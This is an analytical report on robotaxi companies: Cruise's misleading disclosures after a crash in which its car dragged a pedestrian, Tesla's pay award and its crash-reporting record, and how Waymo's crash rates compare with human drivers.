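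Senior leaders met at 6:45 and decided to leave the press statement unchanged. One participant recalled the argument that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. The head of communications, Aaron McLear, later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". His staff kept giving reporters the false account well into the afternoon, and several news outlets repeated it. When a Forbes reporter asked two days later whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise declined to add to its original statement.

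Cruise planned to show officials the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions they asked. Its employees held five briefings on 3 October.

| Audience and time | What happened with the video | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser, 10:05 am | Played twice over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | Kept cutting out; Wood paused it after the first impact and did not resume | No |
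| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 am | Poor connection; Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much it showed | No |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 pm | Not shown; Cruise's employee says he offered it, and the CPUC's analyst denies this | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 pm | Played in full, perhaps six times | Yes, after officials asked |

The last briefing is the best test of Cruise's plan. The connection worked, and city officials soon noticed that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the full video and were as startled as anyone. The plan could therefore work, but only if the connection was good and officials asked the right question about a distressing video. Any of the presenters could have removed the risk of officials missing the movement by describing it in one sentence.

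Cruise's staff understood how much the dragging mattered. Before the NHTSA call, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called it the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case the regulators raised it. During the call, Wood or a NHTSA official remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move a car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

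Soon after the DMV briefing, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement. Another employee had heard secondhand that a participant had said "we dodged a bullet". Nobody contacted either agency that day to explain what it might have missed.

NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 pm, but the DMV did not receive it for another ten days. When the DMV asked on 10 October for footage from nine cameras, Cruise prepared a nine-minute video from six. The video left out the low front views that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. DMV staff objected when they saw it on 13 October, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. Three days later, officials from the DMV and the highway patrol accused Cruise of misleading them.

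### The written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's crash-reporting order left less room for misunderstanding than a video call because it required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had to file a first report within a day, then updates after 10 and 30 days.

Cruise gave the job of drafting the first report to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to Fenrick, to another company lawyer and to the communications director. Colleagues changed the wording so that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed adding what the Cruise car did next. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 that afternoon. NHTSA later recorded in a consent order, a settlement with Cruise, that it already had the full video by then.

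For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the crash and on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA there were no updates, although Forbes had already reported the dragging. Cruise's procedures did not require anyone to check a report if the paralegal thought nothing had changed.

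Quinn Emanuel presents these omissions mainly as a failure of oversight. Koopman points out that the chat messages show that Fenrick and the communications director approved the first draft. Fenrick had discussed the dragging that morning, so lack of information can't explain her approval. She may have read the draft carelessly, or she may have believed that the order covered only the collision itself. Several employees told the firm they had believed this.

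After the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, an employee asked management why the first report had left out the dragging, adding that it must have been "an intentional decision". A company lawyer drafted a reply saying that NHTSA had seen the video and that the report's purpose was to notify the agency that a crash had occurred. Fenrick approved this reply, but the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, did not use it. The reply is hard to reconcile with the order's plain wording, and NHTSA had not seen the full video during the call.

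Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report in early November. One of its lawyers had argued that this was unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover the dragging, but Bleich overruled him after GM urged Cruise to include it.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's conduct on poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. One of its main reasons was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and shown it to the city on the same day, so hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense. This is a fair argument against a coordinated cover-up, but individuals could still have kept quiet and hoped nobody would ask.

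The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, GM. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though GM had pressed for the fuller report to NHTSA. The inquiry is therefore weak evidence about whether GM contributed to the problem.

The firm also interviewed no regulators, so its account of the briefings comes mostly from Cruise's staff and their messages. It also lost some witnesses to layoffs. Cruise had already cut the jobs of two remote assistance operators when the firm tried to reach them; one declined to talk and the other did not reply. Another operator who worked that night told Mathews that nobody from Cruise had asked for their account. Koopman advises readers to assume that the law firm and Exponent both presented Cruise as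 favourably as possible. The damaging messages they did publish are therefore probably the most reliable part of their accounts.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the one-day report. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a fine, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. Less than two months earlier, when Cruise settled with NHTSA over the same reports, it still maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

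The admission and the law firm's conclusion conflict less than they seem to. Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents and warned that its findings might change. Prosecutors later obtained some of Cruise's privileged documents and interviewed witnesses. Most of the firm's evidence of good faith concerned the video, while the charge was about a written report. The offence also covers intent to influence an investigation, which is broader than intent to hide the crash.

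A company may also admit to a charge because a trial would cost it more. No court tested the evidence, and prosecutors named no individual in their announcement. But the admission is stronger evidence than the firm's provisional finding, because Cruise made it against its own interest. It is reasonable to conclude that Cruise meant to influence NHTSA through the report, though it remains unknown who at Cruise intended this.

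The evidence that Cruise misled the public is stronger. Its leaders discussed the dragging, considered correcting their statement and chose not to, while their staff kept repeating a claim that people in the company knew was false. Smith considers this the worst part of the affair. He also objects to talk of Cruise "rebuilding" trust, because it implies that Cruise had already earned trust. He asks instead what Cruise would have to do to deserve it.

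Cruise's conduct may have been fairly normal for a technology company. When a website fails, the firm behind it usually decides what to tell customers and seldom publishes a long inquiry. Plenty of firms would probably have shared less than Cruise did. If Cruise's conduct was normal, replacing a few executives would not have been enough, since new staff from the same industry would bring the same habits. But no comparable inquiry into another robotaxi operator exists, so it is hard to judge whether Cruise was unusually secretive or only seems so because its conduct was better documented.

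The inquiry also reveals much more about Cruise's candour than about the safety of its cars, because Quinn Emanuel and Exponent excluded Cruise's wider safety practices from their work. The clearest link between candour and safety is a decision made on the afternoon of 3 October, when safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the fault. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". They closed the crisis team's online "war room" that evening. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for about three more weeks.

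The added danger in those weeks was probably small, because such crashes are rare. Cruise counted this crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But NHTSA later found five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's reports, including three that caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or types of driving. Either way, Vogt and West made their decision within a day of the crash, before anyone had interviewed the remote staff who saw it.

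### Fines, and the loss of the business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, hours after Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts. It cited the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days. In November it recalled all 950 for a software update that would have kept the car still after it hit the woman.

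Koopman argues that Cruise lost its permits mainly because of how it handled the disclosure. The DMV limited the fleet after the fire engine collision in August but did not shut it down, which supports his argument. However, the woman's injuries were severe, and the DMV's first ground would have applied even if Cruise had been completely open. Candour would have improved Cruise's chances of keeping its permits, or at least of getting them back sooner.

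The fines against Cruise were small. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and a criminal fine of $500,000 followed in November. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving the agency incomplete information and "making misleading public comments" about their dealings. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. After the judge asked why it should not pay more, it paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024).

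The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and Cruise's settlement with the injured woman cost between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. These sums were small compared with the damage to Cruise's business. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and offered to buy employees' Cruise shares at $11 to $12 each, down from about $25. Vogt and his co-founder resigned, and Cruise fired nine executives, including West and Bleich, and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

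As at Uber, being found out cost Cruise far more than fines or damages did. Cruise therefore had a strong financial reason to be open, but the threat of exposure did not make it so. Its leaders seem to have misjudged the risk. Their messages show that they worried much more about another day of bad headlines than about what regulators would do if they discovered the omission. The omission was also unlikely to stay secret, since city officials had seen the full video by the afternoon after the crash.

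GM first tried to reform Cruise. A new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any step in putting cars back on the road. Cruise replaced staff share awards with cash, which reduced employees' personal stake in a quick launch. It resumed testing in three cities with safety drivers. GM stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024, a month after Cruise's admission, so the reforms were never tested in a driverless public service. NHTSA later closed its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, because the recall had addressed the fault and none of the cars were still running.

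The crash may not have been the only reason for GM's exit. Cruise had already cost GM more than $10 billion, and even its 2023 revenue goal was tiny by comparison. But the shutdown ended Cruise's lead over Waymo in San Francisco. "When you're standing still, and Waymo's moving forward—it's a big difference," David Whiston, an analyst at Morningstar, told Mathews seven months after the crash.

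## Tesla's pay plan, safety claims and regulatory filings

Nobody has published an inside inquiry into Tesla's robotaxi service like the one into Cruise. But Tesla, as a listed company, must disclose how it pays its chief executive, and regulators and courts have produced their own records. Outsiders can use these records and disclosures to establish what Tesla rewards and what it has kept secret, but they can learn much less about how its managers weigh a particular danger.

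### How the 2025 pay award works

Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award for Elon Musk on 6 November 2025, with 77 per cent of votes in favour. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the agreement and a summary from the proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote. The award consists of 423,743,904 shares in 12 equal tranches, each equivalent to about 1 per cent of the company. Tesla's preliminary estimate of the award's value was $87.75 billion.

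The award has 12 milestones for Tesla's market value and 12 for its operations, and each tranche requires one more of each. The market value milestones run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. Tesla's average market value must reach each milestone over both six months and 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough.

Eight of the operational milestones are for yearly profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, starting at $50 billion. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, 1 million robots delivered, and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation.

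Musk can reach the operational milestones in any order and could earn 11 of the 12 tranches without the robotaxi milestone, so its value to him depends on what else Tesla has achieved. If Tesla's market value had passed $3 trillion but it had reached only two other operational milestones, the millionth robotaxi would earn Musk a third tranche, worth about $18 billion before tax at that market value. If Tesla had already reached three others, he would already have that tranche, and the millionth robotaxi would earn him nothing until the market value rose further.

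None of the 24 milestones depends on safety. Tesla can take shares back if it restates its accounts and a tranche turns out not to have qualified, but a crash or a recall would not trigger this clawback. A milestone also counts permanently once Musk reaches it, even if Tesla ran a million robotaxis for three months and a regulator then ordered them all off the road.

Safety could still affect Musk's pay indirectly. He receives full ownership of the shares only in 2033 or 2035 and must hold them for at least five years after earning them. He gains only from a rise in the share price above $334.09. He would lose shares he did not yet fully own if the board dismissed him for wilful gross misconduct that materially harmed the company.

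Musk also owned about 13 per cent of Tesla before the award. The company was worth about $1.08 trillion when the board granted the award, so a scandal that took 10 per cent off the share price would have cost him around $14 billion. His stake gives him a strong reason to avoid a crash that would alarm investors, but less reason to prevent a small rise in ordinary crashes, which they might never notice.

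### What would count as a robotaxi

To meet the milestone, Tesla must operate an average of at least 1 million robotaxis a day over three consecutive months. The agreement defines a robotaxi as a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". It does not mention employees in the passenger seat or staff who steer the car remotely, so a car that relied on either might qualify. Directors without a personal interest in the award make the final decision and must interpret the terms in good faith.

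Tying pay to the number of cars rewards expansion but not good driving. The board could also have required the fleet to stay below a certain crash rate, but an executive whose pay depended on reported crashes would have a reason to report fewer. An outside auditor could reduce that problem by checking the figures.

The agreement also has a clause for events outside Tesla's control. If laws, regulations or enforcement policies substantially reduce Tesla's ability to reach the robotaxi milestone, Musk may earn tranches after September 2028 on market value alone. This could make him less eager to push past a cautious regulator, since he could still earn the shares despite a restriction. It could also protect his pay from Tesla's failures. If a state suspended Tesla's service after a series of crashes, the directors would have to decide whether the suspension was outside Tesla's control.

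Tesla's board defended the award as a way to keep Musk, and wrote in an investor presentation, *Schedule 14A* (2025), that he "gets nothing unless he creates significant value for Tesla and our shareholders". That condition is a reasonable answer to the complaint that he could be paid for failure. But shareholders and other road users have different interests, since shareholders gain from faster expansion while pedestrians bear part of the risk.

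### How far the share price depends on robotaxis

Tesla's market value is too high for car sales alone to explain, although its filings do not break that value down by business. When the board granted the award, Tesla's shares traded at about 183 times its profit for the previous 12 months. Carmakers usually trade at a small fraction of that multiple, so most of the price must reflect profits that investors expect later. In its presentation, the board described robotaxis as a "high-margin, substantial growth opportunity", alongside robots and driving software.

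ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla shares, forecast in 2024 that robotaxis would make up almost 90 per cent of Tesla's value by 2029. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving would decide whether Tesla was worth a lot of money or almost nothing. Both had an interest in promoting the idea, but Musk's remark is good evidence of how he saw the stakes three years before the award.

The share price's dependence on robotaxi expectations probably matters more to Musk than the robotaxi milestone. News of a launch can raise the price within hours and bring the next market value milestone closer, while the millionth robotaxi is years away. The dependence also gives Musk more to lose if safety problems are exposed, because investors who paid for a future robotaxi business would sell if they came to believe that the cars were unsafe.

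### Promised dates and actual ones

The award gives Musk until September 2035 to reach the number of robotaxis he once promised for 2020. He has since announced many other dates, and Tesla has met some of them.

| When Musk spoke | What he promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened its first service in June 2025 |
| October 2024 | Cybercab production before 2027 | The Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in September 2026 |
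| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin in June without supervision | Rides began in June, with an employee in each car |
| July 2025 | A service for about half the US population by the end of the year | At the end of the year, Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 2025 | No employees in the cars across large parts of Austin by the end of the year | The first such rides for the public began in January 2026, in a few cars |

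The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025 with a small number of Model Ys, invited passengers and a flat fare of $4.20. Tesla employees, whom the company called safety monitors, usually sat in the passenger seat, where they could stop the car but not steer it in the normal way. A month later, Tesla (2025) told investors that the service was "limited in initial scope".

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June with an employee on board to watch each ride, although Musk had promised rides without supervision. This was the safer choice, but it also helped Tesla announce the service on time, before the cars could run without company staff on board.

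In January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla had started to carry passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. The company began by mixing a few unsupervised cars with supervised ones, so outsiders were still trying to work out that August how much of the fleet was unsupervised.

The Cybercab followed on 3 September. Musk sent dozens of the vehicles onto the streets of Austin and held a launch event for invited guests, according to an Associated Press story in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) gives the number as about 1,000. This is probably a misreading of NHTSA's opening notice, which estimates that 1,000 vehicles are under investigation but describes the number in service that day as small.

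A month later, NHTSA gave the same round estimate for Tesla's 2026 Model Y robotaxis and Cybercabs combined. If the estimate is roughly right, Tesla would need about 1,000 times as many cars to reach the milestone.

### The Cybercab query and the school-zone petition

The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and some federal standards assume that a car has them. Tesla maintains that rules about manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). A company that requests an exemption, by contrast, accepts that a standard applies and asks the agency to waive it.

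The braking standard, which has long required that a driver be able to apply the main brakes with a foot control, shows why the distinction matters. Google asked NHTSA about the requirement in November 2015, when it was planning a car without pedals. The agency would treat Google's software as the driver for some purposes, but said the car would still need a foot control unless Google obtained an exemption or the agency changed the rule. Tesla may have a better legal argument than Google had, or may be relying on later changes to the standards, but it kept its answers to NHTSA's questions out of the public file.

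NHTSA's notice opening the query, AQ26002, contains no finding that the car breaks a rule and no mention of a crash. A car could fail the brake pedal requirement and still stop well. Likewise, a favourable result would show that the Cybercab meets the standards, but not how well it drives.

Critics already regard Tesla's approach as evasion, as in the title of Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). Like Tesla, Zoox certified its own vehicle, in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and the matter ended in 2025 when Zoox accepted an exemption for its demonstration vehicles. Unlike Zoox, Tesla began commercial service having already seen how the agency responded to such a certification. It was confident in its legal reading, or willing to risk the agency's disagreement.

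On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. It opened a review, DP26010, on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) gives three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence and lists no crashes or injuries.

Anyone can file such a petition, and NHTSA reviews it to decide whether to investigate. The law gives the agency 120 days to decide, which would be until late January 2027. Three videos are too few to establish how often the cars speed, but the allegation matters because every car in a fleet may run the same software, and a car that misreads one school-zone sign could misread many others.

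### Driver assistance, marketing and the Benavides verdict

Tesla has a much longer regulatory record with Autopilot and FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance systems in its customers' cars. Because a person supervises these systems, their crashes are poor evidence of how a driverless Tesla performs, even though the software is related. The record is more useful for judging how Tesla responds to warnings, describes its products and deals with investigators.

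NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led Tesla to recall about 2 million cars in December 2023 and strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Four months later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024, it began investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. A year later, it opened an investigation into FSD running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes.

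Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was the most crashes in any month, but more drivers may be using the system for more miles, so the record does not show that it has become more dangerous.

Tesla says that human drivers have up to nine times as many serious collisions as cars using FSD. This is weak evidence that a driverless service would be safe, because a person was supervising the FSD cars and may have prevented many crashes. The comparison can also mislead if a larger share of FSD miles are on motorways, or if more of the FSD cars are newer and have better safety equipment.

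Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained of "serious statistical problems" in a June 2026 letter to the head of NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also cited former Tesla workers who had labelled road markings and other details in videos from FSD cars. They described cars that hit a concrete wall, failed to avoid roadworks and nearly struck children. One would not ride in a Tesla robotaxi even if paid. The workers saw real failures, but companies choose much of their training footage because something difficult happened, so the workers' impressions may exaggerate how common such failures are.

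More recent figures suggest the record may be worsening. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reported that Tesla's driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments rose by 160 per cent on highways and 186 per cent elsewhere in the first nine months of 2026. It also found that crashes had increased faster than miles driven. Part of the increase may come from harder driving, because the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 per cent in a year, but that shift cannot explain the rise on highways.

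In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the system names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the judge's findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain.

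In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding that its advertising had been false. That finding is the clearest official one that Tesla has overstated what its cars can do. The change in marketing came after more than three years of dispute, and it shows that the threat of losing a licence in a large market can change the company's behaviour.

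The most important court case began with a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and his Model S drove through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

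Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The company said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. The damages are large for a single crash but equal about 0.02 per cent of Tesla's market value at the time of the pay award, so damages of this size would have little effect on the company's finances.

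The trial also revealed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes, although the company told the family's lawyers for years that it could not find the data. An expert hired by the family recovered a copy from the car's computer. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses Tesla of trying to hide the data from the court. A lawyer for Tesla later called the company's handling of it clumsy and denied that anyone had acted deliberately. Whether or not Tesla hid the data deliberately, the family needed a lawsuit and a forensic expert to obtain information the company already had.

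### The crash narratives Tesla withheld

Companies that report a robotaxi crash to NHTSA fill in fields such as the date, city and speed, and write a narrative of what happened. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems that withheld every narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo and Zoox let the agency publish theirs, and Waymo also releases its mileage.

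Tesla marked its narratives "confidential business information". US law lets an agency withhold commercial information from the public if a company normally treats it as private. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, companies have not had to prove that publication would cause them substantial competitive harm. Tesla argued such harm anyway when the Washington Post sued for NHTSA's driver-assistance data, saying rivals could use it to judge each version of its software. The argument is plausible for details such as software versions but harder to accept for a plain account of a car reversing into a pole, particularly when competitors were publishing similar accounts about themselves.

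In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 crash narratives it had filed by then. Most of the crashes were not the fault of its system. EVwire, which compiled the texts, reports an average speed of 5.9 miles an hour and no major injuries. In several cases, the Tesla was stopped when a car, bus, scooter or pedicab ran into it.

The secrecy had therefore probably made the service look more dangerous than it was. But it had also concealed that in two of the crashes, a remote employee had taken over the car after the automated system got stuck. One employee drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph the following January. Both crashes happened in Austin with an employee in the car and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

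These crashes were slow, but they revealed a hazard that a count of software failures would miss. A remote driver sees the street through cameras and a mobile connection, and has less sense of the car's position than someone inside it. A third crash of this kind followed in Houston. Electrek (2026) reported in July that the report on that crash was the first of Tesla's 22 robotaxi crash reports to list the operator as remote. Motorhead counted five interventions by remote staff in the reports available by late November.

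Tesla has continued to release narratives for its robotaxis. One from September 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a car that drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 mph. The car had two passengers, one of whom reported seeking medical care. The account is short but detailed enough for the public to judge roughly what went wrong.

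The change has not extended to driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with the system engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another redacted account, of a crash that killed a man in New Jersey. Such reports show that the system was on, but not whether it caused the crash or whether the driver had overridden it.

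In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had filed many crash reports months after the crashes, although the rules at the time required them within one to five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told the agency it had fixed the problem. Carelessness can cause late reports as easily as concealment can, but either way they delay the agency's search for patterns.

### Whether the incentives changed a safety decision

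Tesla has a good argument that it launched cautiously. It began with a few cars in one part of one city, put an employee in each, and expanded the service in steps. "We are being super paranoid about safety, so the date could shift," Musk wrote shortly before the Austin launch. Tesla also told NHTSA it would expand the Cybercab gradually. The low speeds and minor injuries in the first 17 narratives are what one would expect from a careful start. But the cars had driven too few miles by then to reveal much about the risk of a fatal crash.

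The missed dates also count in Tesla's favor, because they show that a public deadline did not override every other concern. Musk had promised that the company would remove its employees from cars across much of Austin by the end of 2025, and it did not. Managers may have held back out of caution, or because the software failed too often to leave them a choice.

The timing of the pay award is weak evidence that it led Tesla to start driverless rides. Tesla carried its first passengers without an employee in the car about 11 weeks after shareholders approved the award, but Musk had promised driverless rides since 2019 and had set the Austin timetable before the board offered him these shares. The award strengthened an ambition he already had and that most of his wealth already depended on.

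To show that pay or the share price affected safety, an investigator would need evidence from inside Tesla before January 2026, such as how often employees had to intervene, what failure rate engineers considered acceptable, and whether anyone asked for more time. At Uber, a manager's email and internal planning documents supplied some of this evidence, and at Cruise, staff chat messages did. Tesla has not published equivalent records about its robotaxis, so the link between its incentives and any particular safety decision remains an inference. A lawsuit could force Tesla to disclose some of them, as the Benavides case did with the data from a single car.

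## Waymo's crash rates, recalls and freeway ban

Waymo publishes much more about its driving than Tesla does, including its mileage, so researchers can estimate how often its cars crash. The estimated crash rates are very low. Yet Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways twice in 2026 because they kept driving into roadworks. Its record is therefore a useful test of whether a low crash rate is evidence that a company is careful.

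### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

The basic calculation is simple:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes ÷ robotaxi miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Human crash rates are the harder part of the comparison to measure, because nobody logs every mile that people drive or every crash they have. Lawrence Blincoe and colleagues at NHTSA estimated in 2023 that police receive no report of 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Researchers therefore prefer to compare outcomes that are more likely to be reported, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and often raise the human injury rate to allow for missing reports.

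Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers also have to count the same thing for both. Suppose people drive 50 million miles and have 100 crashes, each between two cars. That is two crashes per million miles, but four crashed cars per million miles. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, including those where another driver hit it, so its rate should be compared with the four crashed cars per million miles.

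Crash rates also depend on where cars drive. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If they do 30 per cent of their driving downtown, the city's average is 1.9. A robotaxi that does 80 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 3.4. If it has one injury crash per million miles, its rate is 47 per cent below the city average but 71 per cent below that of people driving in the same places. Waymo's researchers make this kind of adjustment by dividing cities into small areas, and it usually favours Waymo because its cars spend so much time on busy streets. The adjustment is reasonable, but a critic needs detailed mileage data to check it.

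### Waymo's results and who produced them

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Sataua reports that the company found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Two earlier versions, both written by Waymo employees, passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, or roughly 0.6 per million miles against 2.8 for human drivers. The same team's 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 79 per cent fewer. The estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so luck is a very unlikely explanation, but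 a flaw in the method could affect all three analyses.

A flaw in the correction for unreported crashes could account for at most a small part of Waymo's advantage. If the 82 per cent figure includes the correction that Waymo's researchers used in their journal articles, removing it entirely would reduce the figure to about 74 per cent.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compares liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. Compared with human-driven recent models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's objection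 that the average car on the road is too easy a standard. The injury result is based on two Waymo claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

The most independent estimate comes from the insurers' institute, which used Waymo's mileage and found a 68 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes. That category is broader than injury crashes, so the estimate is consistent with Waymo's 82 per cent.

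Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. He also thinks that matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that a service has to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

Of these figures, only the insurance claims measure blame, and only to some extent. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An injury crash of this kind counts against Waymo in its statistics whatever the agencies conclude about fault.

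### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so death rates are much harder to measure. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was lower than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*, a company needs enough miles for that chance to fall to 5 per cent. This happens when *rn* reaches about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So:

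*n* = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by the end of June 2026, and at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, and another vehicle then hit and killed him.

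With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and Waymo would need about 578 million miles to pass the test. At 270 million miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on its death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in the formula. At the human rate, there would have been about 2.9 deaths over the same distance, and chance could easily produce the difference between 2.9 and two.

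Other drivers seem to have caused both deaths. Excluding those deaths would lower Waymo's limit to 1.11 per 100 million miles, still slightly too high to pass the test, but the human rate would then also have to exclude deaths that other people caused. If that halved the human rate, the test would require 550 million miles instead of 275 million.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo's fatal-crash record is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that its cars prevent deaths. The case that they do rests mainly on the large fall in serious injuries, which are common enough to measure and usually result from the same kinds of crash as deaths.

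### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla's driverless record is almost impossible to judge for the same reason. Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026. An employee was in the car for 19 of them. The other 24 happened over nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 reported crashes per million miles, but that count includes minor bumps and crashes in which another car hit a stationary Tesla.

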